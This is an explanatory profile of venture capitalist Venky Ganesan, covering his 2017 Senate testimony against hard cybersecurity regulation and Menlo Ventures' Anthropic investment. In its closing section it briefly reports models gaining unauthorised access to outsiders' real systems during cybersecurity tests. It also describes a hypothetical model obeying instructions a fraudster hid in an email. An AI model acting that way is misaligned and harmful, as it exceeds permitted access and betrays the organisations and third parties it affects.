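# Venky Ganesan on AI regulation and the AI economy

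## Ganesan's career and his role at Menlo Ventures

Venky Ganesan is a Silicon Valley venture capitalist and one of three managing partners at Menlo Ventures, a firm founded in 1976 that owns a stake in the AI company Anthropic. He invests mainly in cybersecurity and AI infrastructure. From 2016 to 2017 he chaired the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which lobbies for the US venture industry, and in March 2017 he testified to the Senate in that role.

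Ganesan has spent most of his career choosing companies to fund and then sitting on their boards. He studied mathematics and economics at Reed College and engineering at Caltech, and is not an AI researcher. His views on AI are of interest because he knows how its financiers think and has an obvious motive to be optimistic. His firm stands to gain a great deal if AI companies do well, and he used to speak for an industry that wanted lighter rules for startups.

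### How a venture firm works

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few large successes will make up for many failures. A venture firm sets up each fund as a partnership (NVCA, 2017). The firm is the general partner and makes the decisions, while the limited partners (pension funds, endowments, insurers, wealthy families) put up most of the money. The limited partners commit a sum at the outset, say $100 million between them, and the firm draws it down in "capital calls" as it finds companies to back. After first investing in a startup, the fund typically reserves three or four times that amount for the startup's later funding rounds.

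In an interview for Xconomy's *Pre-Election Day, VCs And Others Already Lobbying To Keep Low Tax Rate* (2016), Ganesan explained the two ways the partners earn money. The firm charges a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the capital it manages, or $4 million on a $200 million fund. If the investments return more than an agreed threshold, the firm also keeps about 20 percent of the profit, known as "carried interest". Ganesan called this the larger and less predictable part of a partner's pay.

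Carried interest depends on exits, because shares in a private company are very hard to sell until the company goes public or someone buys it. By NVCA's figures for 2016, the average wait from first venture money to exit was 5.8 years for an acquisition and 7.6 for a stock-market listing. Until then, a fund's gains are mostly estimates. For example, Menlo Ventures (2025) reported to the Washington State Investment Board, which invests the state's pension money, that the board had paid $1,104 million into Menlo's active main funds by the middle of that year and had received $517 million back. The board's share of the funds' unsold holdings was valued at another $1,589 million. The investment looked good, at 1.9 times the money paid in, but three quarters of that value was still an estimate.

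Most individual venture investments fail. In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Venky Ganesan*, Ganesan (2017) cited research by Shikhar Ghosh of Harvard Business School, who found that 75 percent of venture-backed startups do not return their investors' capital. He also cited the investment firm Correlation Ventures, which looked at more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that 64.8 percent returned less than the sum invested. Seven months earlier, he had told Xconomy that 40 percent of startups never yield any investment income. These figures can all be true because the first covers companies, the second covers financings, and the third appears to cover only total losses. By either of the first two measures, a fund depends on a minority of its investments for its returns, and one very large success can make up for many failures.

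NVCA's yearbook cites a survey in which the median venture capital firm closed about four deals a year and looked at roughly 100 companies for each one it backed. After investing, a partner often takes a board seat, helps the company hire executives and introduces it to customers. In his testimony, Ganesan compared entrepreneurs to the players on a baseball team and venture capitalists to the coach and managers. He told the senators that in the three weeks before the hearing he had negotiated a chief executive's pay, persuaded a young marketing executive to join one of his companies and urged prospective customers to buy from another.

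### From Globespan to Menlo

Ganesan started as a program manager at Microsoft, then worked for the consultancy McKinsey in Los Angeles and Johannesburg. He co-founded Trigo Technologies, which made software for managing product information, and IBM later bought the company. He began investing in earnest at Globespan Capital Partners, where he was on the investment team from the firm's start and rose to managing partner.

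According to his profile on Menlo Ventures' website, Ganesan led Globespan's investments in Palo Alto Networks, Upwork and Redfin. Palo Alto Networks makes firewalls, Upwork (oDesk when he backed it) is a marketplace for freelancers, and Redfin is an online estate agent. All three went public. He also had several respectable sales to larger companies, including the storage firm Virident, which Western Digital bought for $685 million. Palo Alto Networks probably did the most for his reputation. Globespan invested in 2007, the company listed in 2012, and its market value was over $10 billion by the time of the Senate hearing.

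Menlo Ventures (2013) announced on 20 February 2013 that Ganesan had joined as a managing director. In Xconomy's *Menlo Ventures Steps into the Spotlight* (2013), before he was known for security, he said he was keen on "remote work" and "the last-minute economy", in which people with smartphones stop planning their dinners and trips in advance. He also said that venture firms matter too much to the economy to stay out of the press, and he pointed to the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz as proof that press attention builds a brand. His later press quotations should be read with that in mind, since by his own account being quoted is part of how a venture firm competes.

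Menlo Ventures was already old by Silicon Valley standards when Ganesan joined. H. DuBose Montgomery, a 27-year-old electrical engineer who had just left Bell Labs, founded it in 1976, according to the firm's *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). Menlo invested early in the drugmaker Gilead, Hotmail, Uber, and Siri, which Apple later bought. At the time of Ganesan's testimony, the firm managed about $4.5 billion and had backed more than 400 companies. By mid-2025 it had invested $7.0 billion over its lifetime and paid out more than $8.8 billion to its limited partners. In June 2026 it announced the largest fundraising in its history.

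US venture investors put $69.1 billion into companies in 2016, the year Ganesan took over at NVCA. In 2025 they invested $320 billion, 65.4 percent of it in AI, according to NVCA (2026).

Ganesan's own portfolio has drifted towards security over the same period. As of December 2025, his Menlo profile listed ten board seats:

- in security: Abnormal Security, Appdome, Aurascape, BitSight, Obsidian and Sonrai Security;
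- elsewhere: Aisera (AI for customer and staff support), ConverzAI (AI for recruiters), MealPal (lunch subscriptions) and Unravel Data (tools for running large data systems).

In its 2025 presentation to the Washington board, Menlo summed up Ganesan's current themes as "security for AI" and "AI for security". The first means protecting businesses that use AI. Aurascape, which Menlo first backed in 2025, sells this protection. The second means using AI to catch attackers, as Abnormal does with malicious email. Both markets grow as AI spreads, so Ganesan would have a financial interest in AI's growth even without Menlo's investment in Anthropic.

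### Who led the Anthropic deal

Menlo says that Matt Murphy led its first investment in Anthropic, in 2023, which grew into the largest investment the firm has ever made. Murphy joined Menlo in 2015 and, like Ganesan, is one of its three managing partners. He also leads the Anthology Fund, which backs startups building on Anthropic's technology. Menlo finances the fund and runs it with Anthropic. Menlo describes Ganesan's work as cybersecurity and infrastructure, and the portfolio on his profile page does not include Anthropic.

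Some investor directories give a different account. Draftboard's *Venky G*, a listing of the kind founders use to find investors, lists both Anthropic and Uber among the companies he has invested in. The directory seems to have listed the firm's holdings under one partner's name. Menlo already held Uber shares in the autumn of 2012, some months before Ganesan arrived, and the firm credits that investment to the third managing partner, Shawn Carolan. The mistake is easy to make because partners themselves say "we" when they talk about the firm's investments. In a post on Menlo's website welcoming a new partner, Matt Kraning, Ganesan counted Anthropic among "the companies we've backed".

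As a managing partner, Ganesan answers for the whole firm, and part of his job is raising money from limited partners. He and Murphy attended a meeting of the Washington board's private markets committee in December 2022, according to the minutes of the Washington State Investment Board (2022). Menlo had not yet invested in Anthropic. They returned on 4 September 2025 to pitch two new funds, and Anthropic was central to the pitch. One of the three points in Menlo's "strategy to win in AI" was to hold a major position in a company that builds foundation models, the large general systems on which other AI products run. By then, Washington had also invested in two special-purpose vehicles, one-off funds that Menlo had set up to buy Anthropic shares.

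The Washington State Investment Board's *Private Markets Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that committee members asked what Menlo's partnership with Anthropic involved. Albourne, the board's outside adviser, liked Menlo's focus on AI but warned that it brought some concentration risk. The committee then voted to recommend $175 million for the early-stage fund and $200 million for the later-stage fund, for which the board's staff had suggested $225 million.

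The evidence shows only that Ganesan helps run Menlo Ventures, which invested in Anthropic, and that he has helped raise money on the strength of that investment. Menlo has not published anything showing that he helped find or negotiate the deal. It also does not publish how its partners divide the carried interest, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Anthropic is worth to him personally.

### Chairing the industry's lobby

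Ganesan became chair of NVCA's board for the 2016–2017 term on 5 May 2016, at the association's gala in San Francisco, succeeding Jon Callaghan of True Ventures. His chair-elect, Scott Kupor of Andreessen Horowitz, succeeded him and served until 2018, as NVCA's *Borisy Will Serve as 2018-2019 Chair* confirms. The chair is a working investor who serves for a year. A salaried president, Bobby Franklin, ran the association day to day on behalf of more than 300 member firms.

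In a statement that Private Equity Wire carried when he took office, Ganesan said venture capitalists had a duty to see that "entrepreneurship flourishes in all parts of the country". In its wish list for 2017, which did not mention AI, the association asked Congress to keep the tax breaks for long-term investment in startups and to create a visa for immigrant founders. It also wanted more federal money for basic research and an easier path to the stock market for small companies. It complained that laws written with large incumbents in mind were holding startups back, and hoped the new Trump administration would loosen them.

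Ganesan's public advocacy was mostly about the tax on carried interest. US law treats carried interest as a capital gain, which in 2016 meant a top rate of 23.8 percent, against 43.4 percent for ordinary income. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both promised to end the difference. "It's basically doubling our tax rate," Ganesan said in a Bloomberg story that Accounting Today ran as *VCs Contend Their Carried Interest Isn't Like the Other Guys'*. He argued that a higher rate would lead to fewer new funds and push investors towards safer, more mature companies and away from fields such as medicine and clean technology.

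When Xconomy's reporter asked whether he would quit if the rate went up, Ganesan said, "No, I would not." He explained that he had already had years of success and was worried about future investors in places like Michigan, Oklahoma and Texas. His candid answer weakened the argument considerably. The association was retreating on the same point. Fortune's *The New Case Against Clinton’s and Trump’s War on Carried Interest* (2016) reported that Franklin now accepted that current venture capitalists would keep investing, and argued instead that a higher rate would deter the next generation, especially outside the big technology hubs. That claim is much harder to test because future investors can't be surveyed yet.

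Several prominent investors disagreed with Ganesan. Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures thought that taxing carried interest as income would be fair and would not reduce the flow of money to startups. Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, called the lower rate "ridiculous". Critics' more basic objection, as Xconomy described it, was that limited partners put up most of the money at risk, so a venture capitalist's share of the profit looks more like pay for work. Ganesan answered that venture capitalists also invest in their own funds and work "in the trenches with entrepreneurs". The reporter noted that this last point somewhat supports the critics' view that the profit share is pay for work.

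Ganesan's claim about the cost of the tax break was better supported. He put it at about $2 billion a year, citing the Congressional Budget Office. Victor Fleischer, a tax law professor, had estimated $180 billion over ten years, about nine times as much. But Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a critic of the break, estimated $25 billion over ten years, close to Ganesan's figure. Congress kept the lower rate in its 2017 tax law and added a three-year holding period, which matters little to funds that wait five years or more for an exit.

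### Where his views can be found

Ganesan has never published a long piece on AI policy. The fullest single source is his written testimony of 22 March 2017, which he gave expressly as NVCA's chair. It is about ten pages long, with four paragraphs on AI. The hearing was about cybersecurity, but his "greatest recommendation" to the senators was to use tax, immigration, patent and research policy to encourage new companies, which closely matches NVCA's agenda. NVCA issued a press release about his appearance the same day.

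Apart from the testimony, Ganesan's comments are scattered across press articles, mostly as a sentence or two that a reporter picked from a longer conversation. The two Xconomy articles are the most useful from his earlier years, because the reporters gave him room to explain himself and, in 2016, challenged him. He also gave some broadcast interviews, starting with a CNBC appearance alongside Franklin in August 2016, and wrote a little for Menlo's website. Menlo's market reports and fundraising documents are far more plentiful, but they are the firm's work, and it is often impossible to tell which partner is responsible for a given line. The Washington minutes for September 2025 are typical. They attribute a remark about global competition for AI talent to Ganesan by name, but credit the judgement that the AI investment cycle was still in its "early to mid-stages" only to "Menlo staff".

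## His 2017 Senate testimony and his views on regulation

On 22 March 2017, Ganesan testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on how AI and other new technologies would affect cybersecurity. Five months earlier, attackers had hijacked a huge number of webcams, video recorders and other household devices and used them to flood Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic. The attack also took down Amazon, Twitter and *The New York Times*. The devices were easy to hijack because many still had their factory passwords. Several senators wanted to know whether the government should force manufacturers to make their devices more secure, and Ganesan mostly argued that it should not.

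Four other witnesses testified with him: Caleb Barlow of IBM, Steve Grobman of Intel Security, Malcolm Harkins of the security company Cylance, and Eric Rosenbach, a former chief of staff at the Pentagon. The Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *The Promises and Perils of Emerging Technologies for Cybersecurity* (2018), includes the questioning and the witnesses' later written answers. It is a better guide to Ganesan's views than his prepared statement alone, because some senators challenged him and his written answers differ from what he said at the hearing.

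### What he told the senators about AI

In his written testimony, Ganesan named three milestones in AI: IBM's Deep Blue winning at chess, IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google's AlphaGo winning at Go. He attributed recent progress to cheap cloud computing, better learning techniques and very large data sets. He wrote that AI did well on narrow problems like these, but that general-purpose AI, which is not confined to such tasks, was far off and "no credible expert" expected it before 2045. When he spoke to the committee, he said only that estimates put it at "2045 or beyond".

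He was similarly calm about AI as a weapon. He said AI was "far from" being able to hack any infrastructure in a general-purpose way, though people could make some progress with machine learning. He said most experts saw little reason for attackers to pay for expensive AI research, because tricking people into clicking on bad links already worked so well.

Ganesan preferred to think of AI as "man plus machine" rather than man versus machine, and gave security alerts as an example. A large organisation's security software produces far more warnings than its staff can check, and Barlow told the committee that an average security team sees 200,000 events a day. Ganesan expected AI to handle the routine ones so that experienced people could investigate the serious ones. Investors were already backing this approach. By his figures, 15 security startups using AI raised $203 million in 2016, slightly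 more than such companies had raised in the nine years from 2006 to 2014.

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked how AI would change cybersecurity over the next decade. Grobman warned that attackers often adopt new technology faster than defenders, and said they were starting to use AI to choose their victims. Ganesan said that Facebook and Google were spending millions of dollars to recruit AI specialists, and that the United States should attract the best ones from abroad to its universities and get them to stay and start companies. He also said that AI would do "a lot of really impressive things" within 15 to 20 years.

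### How the forecasts have held up

Ganesan presented 2045 as the earliest date that anyone serious would give, which was wrong even at the time. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked several groups of AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, as they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Ganesan could fairly have said that 2045 was near the middle of expert opinion, especially since the most-cited researchers in the survey were more cautious, with a median of 2050.

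Some well-known people gave much earlier dates. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who was then a director of engineering at Google, had predicted for more than a decade that AI would reach human level by 2029. (Kurzweil also used the year 2045, but for the "singularity", when he thinks machine intelligence will have vastly outgrown ours. Ganesan cited no source, so it is hard to know whether he mixed up the two.) Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo, was harder to dismiss as a showman than Kurzweil. Legg wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028.

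Ganesan's statement about hacking was a fair description of 2017, and he did not say when that might change. AI models have since become much better at finding security flaws and breaking into networks. But a test with nobody defending the network is easier than a real attack, and breaking into one network falls far short of hacking "any infrastructure".

His reasoning about incentives has held up less well. He was probably right that criminals would not fund expensive AI research while simple tricks kept working. But AI companies funded it for their own purposes, and the models they built turned out to be good at hacking too.

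### His five recommendations

Ganesan ended his prepared testimony with five proposals for the committee:

1. Modernise government procurement so that agencies can buy security software from startups.
2. Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) update its voluntary cybersecurity guidelines, the NIST framework, at regular intervals, and write tests for comparing security products objectively.
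3. Change the law so that companies can share data about attacks with each other and with the government without fear of being sued.
4. Train a generation of "cyberwarriors", perhaps at a national academy modelled on the Naval Academy.
5. Build up a deep market in cyber insurance, so that companies can pool the cost of breaches too large for any of them to bear alone.

The idea for the academy came partly from Israel, where a programme called Talpiot selects talented teenagers. Ganesan also wanted community colleges to train entry-level security staff in 12 to 18 months, and told the senators this could create a million or more well-paid jobs that companies could not easily move abroad.

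The procurement proposal would have helped his own industry most directly. In a written answer to Senator Jerry Moran, he said that one federal security certification cost millions of dollars, by companies' estimates, and that another took more than two years. Most small security companies therefore never tried to sell to the government. He suggested an easier process for companies with less than $1 billion in revenue. That limit is high for a small company, and it would have covered nearly every company that a venture firm is likely to own.

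### The case against hard regulation

Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma introduced the phrase "hard regulation", by which he meant binding, detailed requirements on how companies build their products. He asked Grobman what harm such rules would do. Grobman said that companies would spend their effort on compliance instead of on the most serious current threats. Ganesan agreed completely, saying that security changes so quickly that a regulator is always "fighting the last war instead of the next war". He preferred setting guidelines and leaving the rest to market forces.

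This is his most persuasive argument, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii described it as the consensus of the panel. It works best against rules that prescribe a particular technology. Harkins complained in writing that companies were still judged under some requirements on how they updated virus signatures, which he considered 20-year-old technology. But the argument is much weaker against simple rules. Barlow, who opposed most compliance mandates, told the committee that manufacturers should not ship devices with default passwords, and that anything connected to the internet must be updatable for as long as it is in use. Rules like these would have blocked the attackers' easiest way into the devices they used against Dyn, and they are unlikely to go out of date soon.

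Schatz accepted that technology would outpace any detailed rule, but asked whether someone should count how many companies were using the voluntary NIST framework if the country was going to rely on it. Harkins said yes. Barlow and Grobman were open to studying the matter, but wanted other security frameworks to count as well. Ganesan did not say yes or no, but said he liked market forces and began to explain how insurers could check whether companies followed the framework.

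His argument about small companies came up when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts described Cyber Shield, a bill he was drafting. Manufacturers could choose to put a security rating of one to five stars on a car or a toaster, similar to the Energy Star label for energy use. Ganesan replied that well-intentioned regulations often fall hardest on small companies, which cannot afford expensive lawyers. Markey pointed out that the label would be voluntary, but Ganesan said he still preferred "market-driven initiatives" to government regulations. Markey answered that "the market's had years to do something" and had done nothing. Markey later added that a label would give small companies a way to stand out, and that this should appeal to a venture capitalist.

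Markey had the stronger argument in this exchange. A company that cannot afford to apply for a voluntary label can go without one, although it may lose some customers to rivals that have it. Ganesan's own written testimony also supported Markey's diagnosis. He had written that consumers did not know enough about the risks of connected devices to demand better security, that these products had no well-established security certifications, and that manufacturers had often failed to invest in security as a result. The star rating was meant to fill that gap. Grobman and Harkins raised the more serious problem that a device with five stars on the day of sale might have many known security holes three years later. Markey suggested that the rating could take into account whether a device could adapt to new threats.

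Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut asked whether the government should treat an insecure device as a defective product, like a toy with lead paint, and make companies recall it if they could not fix it with an update. Ganesan answered that webcams in Singapore could still be used to attack American companies whatever Congress did, and that US rules would burden American companies but not their foreign competitors.

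The point about Singapore is correct. Grobman's team had recently put a fake vulnerable device online in Amsterdam, and an infected machine in Vietnam attacked it within 66 seconds. But the point about competitors depends on how Congress writes the rule. If it applies to every device sold in the United States, foreign manufacturers have to meet it too, and American companies would be at a disadvantage mainly when selling abroad. Blumenthal agreed that the problem was global and did not want to handicap American companies, but he thought the reach of these attacks might make insecure devices more dangerous than a bad toy. He did not withdraw his recall proposal.

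### Insurance and ratings in place of rules

Ganesan did have an alternative to regulation, which he called a market-based approach. It had two parts, insurance and security ratings.

Ganesan thought that cyber insurance would change companies' behaviour more than a regulator could, since companies treat regulation as an exercise in compliance. If a retailer wants insurance against a ruinous breach, for example, the insurer asks how well the retailer protects itself before setting a price. Ganesan told Schatz that one question would be whether the company follows the NIST framework. A careless company pays a higher premium, which gives it a reason to improve. The insurer also has a reason to keep its questions up to date, because it has to pay for a breach if they miss a new kind of attack.

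Ratings would do a similar job for customers. BitSight, a startup that began with a small grant from the National Science Foundation, scores organisations from 250 to 900, with higher scores for better security. A bank choosing between two software suppliers can look up their scores and pick the safer one. The supplier that loses the contract can fix its weaknesses and raise its score. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska asked whether private services like this would be enough to make consumers see connected devices as reliable, and Ganesan said they would.

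Menlo had a stake in this answer because it had funded BitSight in 2013 alongside other venture firms. By March 2017, BitSight had more than 700 customers and 225 employees. Ganesan disclosed the investment both in his written testimony and to Fischer. When Senator Gary Peters asked about the security of self-driving cars, he also disclosed Menlo's investment in Uber before saying that the industry needed to do more. Still, he was recommending a Menlo-backed company's product to Congress as a reason not to regulate.

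Ganesan compared BitSight to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which rate the creditworthiness of companies and governments. The comparison was awkward less than ten years after the financial crisis, because both agencies had given top ratings to mortgage securities that then collapsed. A rating is only useful if it is accurate, and the market corrected those ratings too late to prevent the damage.

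The larger difficulty is that the buyer of an insecure device often isn't the one harmed. Grobman used the Dyn attack to explain this to Inhofe, even though he was also arguing against hard regulation. Someone bought a cheap video recorder, and attackers used it to help knock Twitter offline. The recorder still worked, so its owner lost nothing and had no reason to pay more for a safer one. The manufacturer lost nothing either, unless a court made it pay for the damage. Insurers cannot price a loss that the customer will never have to cover. Ganesan's scheme makes good sense for a retailer guarding its own data, but it would need a law that made somebody responsible before it could work for the webcams that had alarmed the senators.

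When Senator Bill Nelson of Florida asked whether voluntary efforts by private companies would be enough against attackers such as Russia, Rosenbach said they would not. In a written answer, he added that a purely voluntary approach had not changed companies' behaviour as much as the country needed. He wanted compliance with the NIST framework to be mandatory in at least some sectors and for federal contractors.

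### What he accepted in writing

After the hearing, the committee's chairman, John Thune, asked the witnesses in writing whether policy should stay voluntary and avoid mandatory compliance measures. Ganesan replied that he "absolutely" believed so. But in other written answers he called for several mandatory measures.

Markey asked whether companies selling connected devices to the government should have to bear financial responsibility for breaches, for instance through insurance. Ganesan said the government should require them to take part in the NIST framework's practices and standards, give a warranty that they would keep their products patched, and hold a minimum amount of cyber insurance. He had told Thune that the same three measures should be encouraged through "market incentives". He told Senator Tammy Duckworth that, for critical infrastructure such as power grids and dams, the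 government should set minimum security standards and require every vendor to take part in the NIST framework and carry adequate insurance.

Some of this is consistent with what he had said at the hearing. The government is a customer when it buys a webcam, and customers can set their own terms. He had also told Thune that critical infrastructure was his biggest fear, because only the government could protect it. Compulsory insurance leaves companies free to decide how they build their products, so it is not hard regulation in Inhofe's sense. But if vendors must take part in the NIST framework, its guidelines are no longer voluntary for them. Ganesan's written position was close to Rosenbach's, and much further from "let the market decide" than a reader of the transcript would expect.

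Ganesan was the only one of the five witnesses to answer Markey's question with a clear yes. Barlow thought that compulsory insurance would raise prices and slow the spread of new technology. Rosenbach feared that strict liability terms would drive vendors away from government contracts, and Harkins noted that insurance pays out only after the harm is done. Grobman flatly said no, calling the cyber insurance market "extremely immature" because insurers lacked data on these devices, agreed standards for judging them, and a reliable way to determine fault afterwards. He warned that startups would have to raise extra money from investors to pay the "cover charge", applying Ganesan's own argument about small companies to insurance, the remedy Ganesan preferred.

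### NVCA's account and later AI laws

In its press release about the hearing, NVCA listed all five of Ganesan's recommendations and quoted his remarks on AI and hacking. It left out the 2045 forecast and took no position on laws about AI itself. The senators did not ask Ganesan for a position on such laws either, because the rules they discussed were about the security of connected devices.

Ganesan has made no known later statement on AI regulation, including California's SB 1047 (a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models), proposals for federal law to override state AI laws, and the AI bills before Congress in 2026, so his current view is unknown.

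## Menlo's investment in Anthropic and the business case for safety

Menlo Ventures, Ganesan's firm, first invested in Anthropic in May 2023, when the company had no revenue. Anthropic develops the Claude models and presents itself as unusually worried about the dangers of AI. When its shares began trading in November 2026, Menlo's stake was worth over $20 billion. Menlo therefore has a large financial interest in whether an AI company can make more money by being careful, a question nobody raised at the 2017 hearing.

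### From the first round to the stock market

The 2023 round raised $450 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Spark Capital led it and Menlo joined, according to a Reuters story that VCCircle ran as *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026). Matt Murphy, who led the deal for Menlo, said on a podcast in October 2026 that Anthropic had no product at the time, and that by the usual rules such an investment did not belong in any of Menlo's funds. His remarks appear in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026).

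At the time, many observers thought OpenAI had already won with ChatGPT. Menlo believed there was room for another independent developer and that Anthropic had the best team to become one, according to the announcement quoted in 楊 (2026), *押寶AI巨頭Anthropic奏效！Menlo Ventures成功募資30億美元新基金*. The quoted reasons are about the market and the team, not safety.

In 2024 Menlo led a $750 million round in Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion. It was Menlo's largest investment ever, and the firm needed its limited partners to put up extra money for this one deal. Anthropic was happy for Menlo to lead but would not let it share any financial information, so Menlo had to ask institutions such as state pension funds to buy in at $18 billion without seeing a forecast. Murphy recalled worrying for 30 to 45 days that the plan would fail.

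Accounts differ on where the $750 million came from. The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) attributes about $500 million to a special-purpose vehicle and $250 million to Menlo's own fund and people at the firm. Reuters reported that the vehicle itself raised $750 million from limited partners. The Next Web's version is more likely, since Murphy also described a vehicle of more than $500 million. Reuters may have mistaken the size of the round for that of the vehicle, or added several vehicles together. Washington's pension board alone had invested in two of them by September 2025.

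Menlo's Shawn Carolan has called the deal a "bet-the-firm moment". That is a slight exaggeration if The Next Web's split is right, because two thirds of the money came from investors who chose this particular deal. A failure would have embarrassed Menlo badly, but its main funds would have survived.

Menlo invested again in March 2025, when Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3.5 billion round at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion by October 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. They closed that day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price of $83.

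### How much Menlo made

A person familiar with the investment told Reuters that Menlo had invested over $1 billion in Anthropic and held nearly 1.5 percent of the company. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, that stake is worth over $20 billion, or about 20 times what Menlo invested. Lightspeed invested more than $3 billion for just over 2 percent, a stake worth about ten times its investment at the same valuation. At least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

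The value of Menlo's stake depends on how one counts Anthropic's shares. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.8 trillion including those it has promised but not yet issued. That puts Menlo's stake between $19 billion and $27 billion.

Most of the gain belongs to the limited partners. According to Murphy, three investors in Menlo's vehicle had each made more than $1 billion on paper before the listing. Menlo has not published the terms, but if it kept the usual 20 percent of a $19 billion profit, its own partners would share almost $4 billion.

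Twenty times the money is a superb result, yet it looks low beside the rise in Anthropic's valuation:

| Round | Valuation | Rise by the listing, at $1.5 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | $4.5 billion | 333-fold |
| 2024 | $18.4 billion | 82-fold |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 24-fold |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 4-fold |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.6-fold |

Menlo bought some of its shares after 2024, at higher prices, but this can be only a small part of the explanation. If Menlo invested exactly $1 billion, $750 million of it in 2024 and the rest in March 2025, the average rise would still be about 67-fold.

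Dilution matters more. When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The new investors received 6.7 percent of the company, so a holder with 1.5 percent before the round had 1.4 percent after it.

The $750 million bought about 4.1 percent of Anthropic in 2024. By November 2026 Menlo held less than 1.5 percent, including whatever it had bought in other rounds. Anthropic had by then raised money privately four more times and issued notes that convert into shares, but dilution may not account for the whole drop. Menlo could have sold shares, or the figure given to Reuters might leave out shares that belong to the vehicles' investors.

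### The Anthology Fund

Menlo and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund in July 2024 with $100 million from Menlo for startups that use Anthropic's technology. According to Anthropic's announcement, the startups also get $25,000 in free Claude credits, access to Anthropic's products and research, and help from Menlo's partners. The fund looks for companies in AI infrastructure, consumer products, and fields such as healthcare and education, and also backs tools for "trust and safety". By June 2026 it had invested about $250 million in more than 60 companies, or roughly $4 million each on average.

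The deal is good for Anthropic, which gives 60 companies a total of about $1.5 million in credits and gains customers who have built their products around Claude.

The Anthology Fund gives Menlo an early look at promising companies and lets it invest more in the best of them. According to TBPN Digest's *Deedy Das on the Anthology Fund, competing with AI labs* (2025), Menlo partner Deedy Das said the firm takes six to eight months to get to know a startup through the fund before committing to a full stake. Menlo did this with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, and with OpenRouter, which lets developers switch between models from different companies. Other startups in the fund have already been sold to larger companies, Graphite to the coding startup Cursor and Astrix Security to Cisco.

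Having Anthropic in the portfolio also makes Menlo more attractive to founders. "Strong portfolios attract strong founders," Ganesan said in June 2026.

Ganesan is more closely connected to this fund than to the original investment. Sourcery's *Inside Anthropic's $100M Anthology Fund w/ Menlo Ventures* named him as one of six Menlo partners who would work with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and her colleagues to support the startups.

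The arrangement is somewhat circular. Menlo funds a startup, the startup spends some of the money on Claude, and the added revenue helps Menlo's stake in Anthropic. But the amounts are far too small to matter. If the startups had spent the entire $250 million on Claude in a single year, it would have been about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

The startups' bigger worry is that Anthropic, Menlo's largest holding, could launch a competing product. Das advised founders to begin in markets with about $50 million in revenue, too small to interest Anthropic, and to grow before the large AI companies consider entering.

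### Whether safety wins customers

Ganesan has made no known public comment on Anthropic's safety work. Menlo's written case is in a post by Murphy, *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025). He praised "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, and said that it helped businesses trust Claude. But he said developers and large companies kept choosing Anthropic because of its "technical leadership". He also credited its team and its partnerships with Amazon and Google.

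Stellar Moments' *How Anthropic Turned Safety into a Business Advantage* (2026) puts the argument more strongly, summarizing a CNBC feature as "Safety wasn't a sacrifice; it was the product." For example, a bank might want a model to read its customers' emails. A model that leaks private data, or obeys an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email, could cost the bank a lot of money. The bank cannot test for every such failure, so it looks for signs that the developer takes them seriously, such as published safety research. If the bank's compliance department is persuaded, Anthropic wins the contract and can pay for more research. Ganesan had recommended this sort of market pressure to the Senate as an alternative to regulation.

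The investors' site inter.capital claims that Anthropic's governance and safety research have made it "the default choice" in finance, law, defence and healthcare, but offers little evidence. The first selling point it lists is coding, where it says Claude has between 42 and 54 percent of companies' work, against about 21 percent for OpenAI. It credits these figures to "independent" survey data, but they match those in Menlo's own market reports from 2025. Programmers can quickly see whether code works, so success in coding is better evidence that the models were good than that customers trusted the company.

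Customers' behavior when Claude falls behind is a cleaner test of the two explanations. Those who chose it for safety should stay, while those who chose it for quality should start to leave. Something like this happened in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent over three months to $16.8 billion, which was slow for the company. He linked the slower growth to a period when users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's new one impressed people, though he also mentioned seasonal effects and problems with how one model retains data. Quality clearly matters, but revenue growth that fast suggests customers were not leaving in large numbers.

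It would also help to know whether banks and hospitals pay more for Claude than for an equally capable rival, and whether software startups, which have fewer compliance worries, do the same. Customers' reactions to bad news would be another clue. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed before its listing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. If customers are paying for safety, Anthropic should lose some contracts over a disclosure like that.

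Murphy seems to favor the plainer explanation. In October 2026 he said that consumers and companies want the best product, and that developers start with the strongest model and worry about cost later. However, TechCrunch had added "and it's not the model" to the title of a July interview with him, which Recall's *Menlo Ventures' Matt Murphy on why Anthropic is winning* (2026) discusses.

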